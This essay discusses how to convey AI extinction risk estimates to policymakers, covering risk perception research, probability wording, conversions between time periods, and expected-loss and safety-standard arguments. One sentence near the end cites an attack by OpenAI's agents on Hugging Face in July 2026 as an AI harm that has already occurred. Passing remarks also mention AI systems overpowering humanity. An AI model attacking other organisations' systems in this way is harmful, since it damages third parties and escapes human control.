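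A speaker who tells a room that the extinction risk is 1% should therefore expect some listeners to treat it as zero and others to worry. An average of the two reactions would describe hardly anyone, much like the mean in the polls. Admitting that the figure is uncertain may change how many people react each way. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, some exact and some ambiguous. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything, and the rest were willing to pay even more. Estimates of extinction risk are highly ambiguous. If the result carries over, telling listeners how widely experts disagree would lead fewer of them to treat the risk as zero and would make the worried ones more worried.

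Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described both reactions in 1979, in their paper on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory people do not multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They choose as if they multiplied it by a "decision weight", which is too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. In 1992 the two psychologists fitted a formula to people's choices. For losses it is

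w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

where p is the probability and w(p) its weight. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, a 10% chance about 17%, and a 99% chance only about 95%. The weight is not a belief. Someone can know perfectly well that the chance is 1% and still choose as if it were 4%.

This formula can't be relied on to predict how an audience will react to a probability of one in a million. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that the curve is irregular near its ends, because people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. Many estimates of extinction risk fall in that region.

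### When the disaster crowds out the number

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the overreaction a name. As Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes it, people with strong feelings about an outcome concentrate on the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments were:

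| What people paid to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid roughly what the odds implied for the money, but a 99-fold increase in the probability of the shock raised their payment by less than half.

In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the average was $71 for a risk of one in a million and $194 for one in 100,000. When he described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. The vivid description seemed to make the students less sensitive to the probability, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment adds little to the shock study on that point. The clearer result was that, overall, students would pay only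 about twice as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large.

People can neglect differences in probability even without strong feelings. Sunstein reports that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found people willing to pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these figures, and with nothing to compare it with, each just means "small". Seeing two risks together is of limited help. In a study of road injuries, people were willing to pay only 20% more for a cut in risk of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000, though the larger cut was three times as large.

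It is hard to say which of these experiments extinction resembles most. "The death of all humans by 2100" is abstract, and most people rarely think about it. A description of an engineered virus spreading through cities is much closer to the electric shock. If listeners react to it in the same way, they will be about as alarmed at 0.1% as at 10%, and the speaker's estimate will not get across. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* illustrates the scale of the problem, since people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is at least 20 times as likely as the other.

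Sunstein advises governments that want to raise concern about a real danger to dwell on the worst case and leave out the statistics. That may suit a speaker who only wants support for a law, but one who wants the aide to remember the forecasters' estimate would do better to give the probability first, in plain language, and describe the scenario afterwards if somebody asks how extinction could happen.

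Sunstein also describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people read a high and a low estimate of the same danger, one from industry and one from government. They treated the high estimate as more informative, whichever source it came from. A speaker who quotes both LeCun's "effectively zero" and Yampolskiy's 99% may therefore unintentionally push listeners towards the higher figure. Leaving out the range would be dishonest, but the speaker can start with the median and say how many experts gave answers near each end.

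### What people learn from experience

The participants so far had read the probability, but people who learn about a risk from experience tend to make the opposite error. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa the same choices in one of two forms. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read this description, 64% took the certain loss. The others had to learn about the options by clicking two buttons as often as they liked and seeing the outcomes, and only 28% of them took the certain loss.

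The median student sampled each button only about seven times, and a person who samples a 10% event seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20% as rare, and the rarest event they tested had a probability of 2.5%. Extinction estimates of 3% or 10% fall within that range, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is well below it. Small samples should matter even more for risks that low, because someone who samples a 1-in-1,000 event seven times will almost certainly never see it.

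A listener who says "I've used chatbots every day for three years and nothing terrible has happened" is reasoning from a very small sample. Viscusi, Huber and Bell point out in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which is a particular problem with novel risks. To show with 95% confidence that a constant yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, you would need about 3,000 years without the event. Three years without extinction are compatible with almost any estimate the listener is likely to hear, though the lack of a track record is not evidence that the risk is high.

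### "Very unlikely" can mean 10%

Many speakers avoid the trouble with numbers by describing probabilities in words. Several official bodies have tried to give these words fixed meanings, but their definitions differ.

Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" to mean 5% to 20%. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that doesn't include "very unlikely", but its nearest phrase, "highly unlikely", means about 10% to 20%. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. An American intelligence analyst and a climate scientist could therefore both correctly call an event very unlikely when one means 18% and the other means one in a million.

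Some of the estimates from the start of the report look quite different in this official language.

| Estimate | US intelligence | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%: median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 | below the lowest band | remote chance | exceptionally unlikely |
| 3%: median specialist, extinction by 2100 | almost no chance | remote chance | extremely unlikely |
| 10%: Geoffrey Hinton, AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade | very unlikely | highly unlikely | very unlikely |
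| 25%: Dario Amodei, things go "really, really badly" | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |

Hinton is among the best-known people warning of extinction, yet an official who replies "I think that's very unlikely" may have the same probability in mind as he does. They would then disagree only about whether a 10% risk is acceptable. Conversely, an American analyst who hears that forecasters think extinction "very unlikely" may take this to mean 5% to 20%, when the forecasters meant less than 0.5%.

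The scales also work poorly for very small risks. The US bands start at 1%, so the standard has no phrase for the superforecasters' median. The lowest British band runs from 0% to about 5%, so it covers both one in a billion and one in twenty-five. The IPCC's bands overlap, so a risk of 0.38% can correctly be called either "exceptionally unlikely" or "unlikely".

Readers may not follow a published scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from an IPCC report. Readers interpreted the probability phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel did. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range next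 to each phrase, readers agreed better with the panel and with each other, whatever their politics. The study did not test statements about AI, but opinion on AI has also begun to divide by party, so the result is a good reason to put a number next to any probability word.

### Percentages, "1 in N" and pictures

A probability of 0.38% can also be written as 1 in 263 or about 4 in 1,000. The percentage is compact, but many people rarely see percentages below one, and they can easily misread 0.38% as 38%. "1 in 263" avoids that mistake, but this format is awkward for comparing two risks, because a larger number after "1 in" means a smaller risk.

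In *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, Grimes and Snively (1999) asked women at outpatient clinics which of two risks was greater. 73% answered correctly when the risks were given as 2.6 and 8.9 in 1,000, but only 56% did when the same risks were given as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. The 2022 tournament's estimates are therefore probably easier to follow as "4 in 1,000 for the superforecasters and 30 in 1,000 for the specialists" than as "1 in 263 and 1 in 33".

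The format can also affect how large a single risk seems. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin et al., 2011) found that people judge a risk such as 1 in 200 to be greater than 5 in 1,000, though the two are equal. A speaker who uses "1 in N" for the estimates they want listeners to take seriously and percentages for the rest biases the comparison.

These findings are about health, where "4 in 1,000" refers to real patients. There is only one human species, so a listener may reasonably ask, "four in a thousand what?" The figure describes how strongly a forecaster expects extinction, so a lottery is a better comparison than a group of patients. The median superforecaster thought extinction about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of 263 balls.

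Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, looked for ways to help people notice differences between low probabilities. They told participants the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant, compared it with other risks such as death in a car accident, and checked whether participants could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. A brief comparison was not enough, and the researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context, with comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, to draw on their own feelings about risk.

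Car accidents are a useful comparison for extinction risk. About 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the US die on the road each year, or about 1 in 8,500. An estimated 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to an average yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400. On that estimate, an American is slightly more likely to die in an AI extinction in an average year than on the road.

The comparison gives the listener a familiar point of reference, but it can mislead. Statisticians count road deaths every year, whereas the 1% is somebody's judgement, and placing the two side by side makes the judgement look firmer than it is. Road deaths also happen one or a few at a time, and society carries on, so the comparison covers a person's own chance of dying but leaves out everything else that would be lost. A single comparison also tends to suggest how to react, and people who are relaxed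 about driving may conclude that they can be relaxed about AI. Comparing the estimate with both a more likely risk and a less likely one would leave listeners freer to decide.

A picture can also help people understand a small probability. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked people what they would pay for small improvements in safety, and gave some of them a visual aid. The most successful aids were a large field of dots with a few marked, and a scale on which each step is ten times the one before. People who saw these took much better account of the size of the risk than people who saw only the numbers. The scale is useful for extinction estimates because readers can tell apart one in a million, 0.38% and 10% on it. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, the first two both look like zero.

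When people feel strongly about a risk, comparisons reduce their neglect of its probability but do not eliminate it. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, and from radon, a natural radioactive gas that tends not to. People saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening even when the risk was identical. Outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, outrage still had as large an effect as a 2,000-fold difference. Extinction from AI involves companies that many people distrust, so people may react to it more as they do to nuclear waste than to radon.

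### Changing the period

People may dismiss a risk stated per year but take the same risk seriously when it is stated over a lifetime. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, which adds up to about a 1% chance of dying in an accident.

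*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found the same tendency with floods. People who were told the risk of a flood within a longer period, such as 30 years, thought the danger was greater than people who were told the risk for one year. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), a working paper, tested whether a longer period also changes what people do. In each of 15 rounds, participants could pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read only that the chance was 1% per round. The other half read that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%, and they were 11.7 percentage points more likely to pay in the first round. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, the difference was 15.2 points. Among people who lived in flood-prone areas,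 it was only 5.7 points.

The effect did not fade over the 15 rounds of the online game, even among participants who never saw a loss. That matters for AI, where people will also keep seeing that nothing has happened, but the game is weak evidence that the effect would last for decades.

The results don't show that the longer period helped people understand the risk better. One per cent of $45 is 45 cents, so neither choice was better on average, and the 26% figure made people more cautious without correcting any mistake. For someone with a 30-year mortgage, the longer period is at least the relevant one. A speaker who picks a period only because it gives a more impressive number is persuading people and shouldn't claim to be explaining the risk to them.

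Converting between periods takes one formula. If the risk in each year is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the event happens at some point in those years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A constant yearly risk p gives a total risk over n years of P = 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a yearly flood risk of 1% over 30 years, the total is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Rearranged, the formula gives the yearly risk, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 10% risk over a decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. A 1% risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − 0.99^(1/74), or about 1 in 7,400 a year.

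| Chance by 2100 | Chance in ten years | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 74,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 740 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 71 | 1 in 700 |
| 54% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |

The last two rows show why a 10% estimate needs a stated period. At a constant yearly risk, 10% by 2100 means 1.4% in the next ten years, while 10% in the next ten years means 54% by 2100. When the total risk is small, dividing it by the number of years gives nearly the same yearly risk as the formula. When the total is large, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years overstates it. A yearly risk of 1% comes to 52% over 74 years, not the 74% that multiplication gives.

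### Why the formula may not fit AI

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is roughly true of floods on a stable river, but few people who worry about extinction from AI think its risk is constant. In the usual account, the danger depends on somebody building a system that can overpower humanity. The risk is almost nothing until such a system is possible, may then be high for some years, and falls if people learn to control these systems or stop building them.

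Someone might put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and expect all of the danger to fall between 2030 and 2040. The formula gives a risk of 1 in 700 for every year, but their own view implies a risk close to zero in 2027 and about 1 in 95 in 2035. The yearly average doesn't show when the dangerous years begin, which is what an official would most want to know. A more general formula uses a separate risk for each year and multiplies together the chances of surviving each one, but it requires a forecast for every year, which hardly anyone quoted in public has given.

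A second difficulty arises even if the yearly risk is constant, because people are unsure how large it is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no extinction risk and that it poses a risk of 2% a year. Their estimate for the coming year is 1%. Over 74 years, the formula would turn this into 52%, but their beliefs imply only 39%, which is half of the 78% that a yearly risk of 2% would produce. Their estimate can never exceed 50% over any period, because they think there's an even chance that no danger exists. Extending a short-term forecast to the end of the century therefore tends to exaggerate the risk that an uncertain forecaster believes in.

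Chaudhry and colleagues concede that people may pay less attention to a stated probability if they believe that the real one changes over time. The researchers had climate change in mind, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, but the point applies at least as strongly to AI, which changes every few months. The summary also suggests that very small risks may need to be stated over very long periods. If the yearly risk of a flood is 0.1%, insurers might speak of an 18% chance over 200 years, since a 1% chance over a decade may not get people's attention. This would be bad practice for AI, because no forecaster has a basis for assuming that the yearly risk will stay the same for two centuries.

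It is safest to give the probability for the same period the forecasters were asked about. A speaker could tell the aide: "In 2022, forecasters with outstanding records gave a median chance of about 4 in 1,000, or 0.38%, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists gave about 30 in 1,000, or 3%." If the aide asks what that means for the next five years, the speaker can answer that the two medians don't show how the risk is spread over the century.

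## Arguing for action when the audience keeps its low estimate

Suppose a senator's aide has heard the forecasters' figures and still puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand. The usual way to win the aide's support for a law on safety testing is to argue that it is worth paying to reduce a small chance of a huge loss, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. How well this argument works depends on how low the estimate is and how much the law would cost.

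### The expected-loss argument

The argument has four steps:

1. There is some chance that AI kills everyone within a stated period.
2. The loss would be so large that even a small chance of it amounts to a large expected loss.
3. A particular measure would lower that chance by a certain amount.
4. If the expected loss it removes is greater than its cost, the government should adopt it.

The third step is the easiest to skip, but a speaker who shows only that the risk exists has not given the aide a reason to support any particular law.

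Government agencies already do this kind of calculation for road safety and pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, rather than what a person is worth. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,420 a year for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $14.2 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives the same figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year.

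Valued this way, the lives of 340 million Americans total about $4,800 trillion. Suppose the chance of extinction in the next ten years is 1% and a law would cut it by a tenth, to 0.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth about $4.8 trillion, or $14,200 per American. If the chance is one in a million, cutting it by a tenth is worth about $483 million. If the chance is zero, the law cannot reduce it and the argument fails.

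Two adjustments bring these figures down. Agencies discount benefits that arrive later, usually by between 2% and 7% a year, and nobody can be sure that the law will work. The value of a measure is then

value = N × L × r × q / (1 + d)^t

where N is the number of people, L the value of a statistical life, r the reduction in risk if the measure works, q the chance that it works, d the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the benefit arrives. The table uses a 7% discount rate, a wait of ten years and a one-in-five chance of success. The last of these is only an illustration.

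| Chance of extinction in ten years | Value of cutting it by a tenth | After discounting | If the measure has a one-in-five chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.8 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $490 billion |
| 0.1% | $483 billion | $245 billion | $49 billion |
| 1 in a million | $483 million | $245 million | $49 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk estimate has to cover the same ten years as the calculation. Someone who gives 1% by 2100, and thinks the yearly risk is constant, puts the chance for the next decade at about 1 in 740. Removing a tenth of that risk is worth about $650 billion before any adjustment, not the $4.8 trillion that comes from treating 1% as the ten-year risk. The method also works only for small changes in risk. It would value removing a 10% risk at $1.4 million per person, which most people could never pay. This is less of a problem with an audience whose estimates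 are low.

In a meeting, it may be easier to start with a measure's cost and ask how much it would have to reduce the risk to be worth it. A $10 billion programme breaks even, before discounting, if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 480,000. The aide who puts the risk at one in a thousand only has to believe that the programme would remove 0.2% of it. A colleague who puts the risk at one in a million should turn the programme down, because on that estimate even removing the whole risk would be worth only $4.8 billion.

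### What governments should pay, according to published estimates

Shulman and Thornley give the fullest version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

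They then list measures that the US could take against all three dangers, at a total cost of under $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures together would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under 9 billion, that would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They deliberately value each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure at the time, and discount the benefit at 7% a year as if it all arrived at the end of the decade. The benefit is still $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about four-fifths of this, or $517 billion, which exceeds the cost even without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. With the 0.5-point reduction they expect, the standard value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

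The calculation depends on the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley admit they don't fully defend. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. That may be right, but most of the spending is on pandemic measures. Nearly $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for things like vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring sewage for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A speaker therefore can't use the $646 billion as the value of acting on AI. The aide could accept the whole calculation because of the pandemic measures alone.

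In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI on its own, starting from a comparison with Covid-19. Covid killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened, depending on how one counts, and the US lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. He concedes that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

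Jones's model assumes a 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now, if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a life valued at $10 million, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

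These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. An official could easily do this calculation, so a speaker would be unwise to rely on the 15.8% or the 8.1%. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

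In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk falls to zero when the risk is lowered from 1% to 0.1%. A 0.1% risk of losing everyone is still an enormous expected loss, but Jones assumes that spending about $29 trillion would cut the risk by at most a quarter. The aide could therefore accept every step of the expected-loss argument and still reject a costly measure, while supporting a cheap one that removes the same amount of risk.

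### The cost of slower progress

The only cost considered so far is money, but a law that delays AI would also delay any benefits from it. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of better goods and cures for diseases. In earlier work, Jones asked how large a one-off risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

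In that work, the choice was between accepting the risk and giving up the benefits. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a commentary that extends his model, adds the option of pausing to work on safety, which only postpones the benefits, and allows for economic growth from sources other than AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

The expected-loss calculation can also account for a delay in AI. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose a one-year delay held back medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 30,000. At the official value, these lives are worth about $426 billion, so the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11,000 to break even. For the aide, who puts the risk at one in a thousand, that means removing about 9% of it. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, the delay could not be worthwhile even if it removed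 all of it.

The 1% is invented, and the break-even point changes in proportion to it. But the calculation still shows why two people with the same estimate can disagree about a pause but agree about safety tests that cause no delay. A speaker who asks a sceptical audience to support a delay needs to show a much larger reduction in risk than one who asks for research funding.

### When tiny probabilities justify anything

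A listener who thinks extinction from AI is almost impossible may reasonably suspect that the expected-loss argument is the same trick as Pascal's mugging. In that philosophical problem, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to do something unimaginably good with it tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep promising more until even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth seems to make handing over the wallet the better bet. The problem is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

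Whether a tiny reduction in risk can justify almost any expense depends on what the speaker counts as the loss. The sums above include only Americans alive today, which limits the loss to about $4,800 trillion. A measure that lowers the risk by one in a trillion is then worth about $4,800, which would not justify reorganising society. The value is much higher if the speaker also counts everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used 10^16 future lives as a cautious estimate, assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. The same reduction in risk then saves 10,000 expected lives, worth $142 billion at the official value. With larger estimates of the future population, the same reasoning would justify almost any expense.

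Shulman and Thornley recommend leaving future generations out of the case made to governments. They sympathise with longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future matters greatly, but they think one of its main arguments "overshoots". It could justify taking money from pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose inhabitants train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, and many don't share the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed.

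Counting only living people doesn't remove the problem entirely. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing them would still be worth something, and some philosophers hold that people should ignore probabilities that small. Those philosophers have to say where the cut-off lies, and it would be difficult to put it above 1%, since people routinely protect themselves against much less likely dangers.

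In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the arithmetic of the longtermist case without disputing its ethics. He objects to Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The claim is true only if the reduction applies to the whole of the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Bostrom's tiny reduction therefore requires risk to stay that low for ten million centuries, most of them far beyond anyone's influence today.

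His second complaint is that these calculations ignore other dangers. If a programme prevents extinction by a virus, something else may still kill everyone a century later, so the programme saves fewer future lives than it appears to. An existing estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he accounts for a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000.

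In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, he shows that a high estimate of the risk can make reducing it less valuable than people expect. Suppose each century of human life is worth v and each carries the same risk r of extinction. A century that humanity reaches, together with everything that may follow it, is then worth v/r. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting to the next one by f × r. The gain is

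f × r × v/r = f × v

so the risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life. The reason is that people who expect a 20% risk in every century don't expect humanity to last long anyway.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing, getting through the dangerous period secures a very long future. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is weak, but many people who warn about AI believe something like it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the yearly risk may in any case be much lower than Thorstad's examples assume, and that giving humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years would be overconfident.

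Hardly any of this affects the calculation for the 340 million Americans alive today. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century, so it makes little difference to them whether humanity survives the next ten million years. Even one century of human life, Thorstad's upper limit, is a huge amount to save, and he accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, though not astronomically so. His papers are a good reason to leave 10^16 future people out of a briefing, and the aide can support a safety law without counting them.

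### When nobody can check the probability

A more basic objection is that the probability used in the calculation is worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. No such theory exists for the behaviour of future AI. The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter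 of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

Good forecasting records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event, and the other is equally good except that she never goes below 1%. She would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to be fairly sure from their scores that she was the worse forecaster.

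Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "a forecaster felt it was 3%" is not one. This matters most when the restrictions burden particular groups, such as companies that depend on openly released AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

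A speaker can accept most of this and still use the expected-loss argument, because it doesn't need a precise probability. The $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 1 in 480,000, so the aide only has to judge whether the actual reduction would be larger or smaller than that. Officials who reject the programme make the same judgement, even if they don't write down a number. This reply is weaker for expensive measures, because they have to reduce the risk by more to break even and the aide has no more evidence that they would.

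One reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure of their claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and that they would make extinction more likely. The reader thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. That is a fair addition, but it can rule out nearly every policy. For example, a one-year pause looks sensible if the risk is 10% but wasteful if it is one in a million.

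Another reader's comment is harder to answer because it concerns the third step of the argument. A government needs to know how much a law would change the risk, which depends on what would happen without the law. That is fairly clear for carbon emissions. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining risk a law would remove. The figures of a tenth in the table and 0.1 points in Shulman and Thornley's calculation are no better founded than the probabilities of extinction.

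The evidence on pandemic risk is better than the evidence on extinction from AI because pandemics have happened before. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and that Covid cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year. If a measure to reduce extinction risk would also reduce AI harms of a kind that has already happened, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, a speaker might likewise start with those.

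In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking for two numbers instead of one, because he thinks a single probability hides how little anybody knows. He borrows both measures from risk analysis. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting from 1 the strength of the evidence that it won't. For example, you might have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. For a star on the next roll, belief is 1/6, because you know of only one star, and plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars too.

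Two experts can both put the probability of extinction at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to extinction and three-quarters against. The other might have almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, and still say 25% because that little evidence splits in the same proportion. Lohn advises policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't.

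These questions are just as useful with a listener whose estimate is low. The aide may say one in a thousand because the arguments for extinction seem to fail, or because nobody knows and small numbers feel safe. In the second case there is a good case for research, testing and reporting rules, which would show whether the estimate is too low before the government has to decide on anything more drastic. But the two measures don't fit into the expected-loss formula. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.7%, the formula gives a range too wide to set a budget by.

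### Safety standards without an agreed probability

A speaker can also argue for action without discussing the probability of extinction. García Martínez did this with British parliamentarians as a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she argues that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries and should therefore have to meet strict safety standards, as they do.

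In her examples, engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and independent experts review the design. Drug companies have to test a new medicine in several phases before regulators approve it. Aircraft makers have to stress-test every component and get the plane certified before it takes passengers. Each maker has to show that its product is safe, without anyone first having to prove that it will kill people. The aide can therefore support a similar rule for AI without raising the one-in-a-thousand estimate. The public also supports the idea, at least in general terms. In a poll by YouGov and ControlAI, 87% of people in the UK wanted developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before release.

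As García Martínez points out, an opponent can either deny that AI is like these industries or say that their standards are too strict. People with low estimates are more likely to deny the likeness. They may think of AI as office software, which companies can sell without any safety trial. Calling AI a high-risk industry then assumes what the speaker was supposed to show. But AI, like a bridge, can be high-risk without threatening extinction. An AI system that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous enough to need some safety rules.

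Citing hacking instead of extinction makes the argument for safety tests easier to accept, but it also limits what the argument justifies. Someone who agrees to the tests because of hacking may want tests for hacking, and these may do little to prevent a superintelligence from taking control. A speaker who mainly cares about extinction then has to explain why the tests should also look for signs of that risk, which makes its probability matter again.

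The comparison is weakest on testing. Engineers know what load a bridge will carry and how steel behaves under it, but AI developers can't tell from inspecting a model what it will do in every situation, and nobody has a test that would show a superintelligence to be safe. A law that requires proof no one can provide is in effect a ban, and listeners who agreed to a safety standard may feel that the speaker misled them. It is more honest to name the tests the law would require and say what happens to a system that fails them.

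Engineers learned much of what they know from bridges that fell down and planes that crashed. People could learn from a smaller AI accident in the same way, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. This is a reason to test AI systems before release, and also to doubt that the tests will be as good as those for aircraft.

The other reply, that existing standards are too strict, is strongest for drugs. Trials can delay a treatment that works, and patients die while they wait. The downside of slower progress therefore comes up here too, even if the speaker leaves out the probability, because how strict a standard should be depends on how much harm it might prevent.

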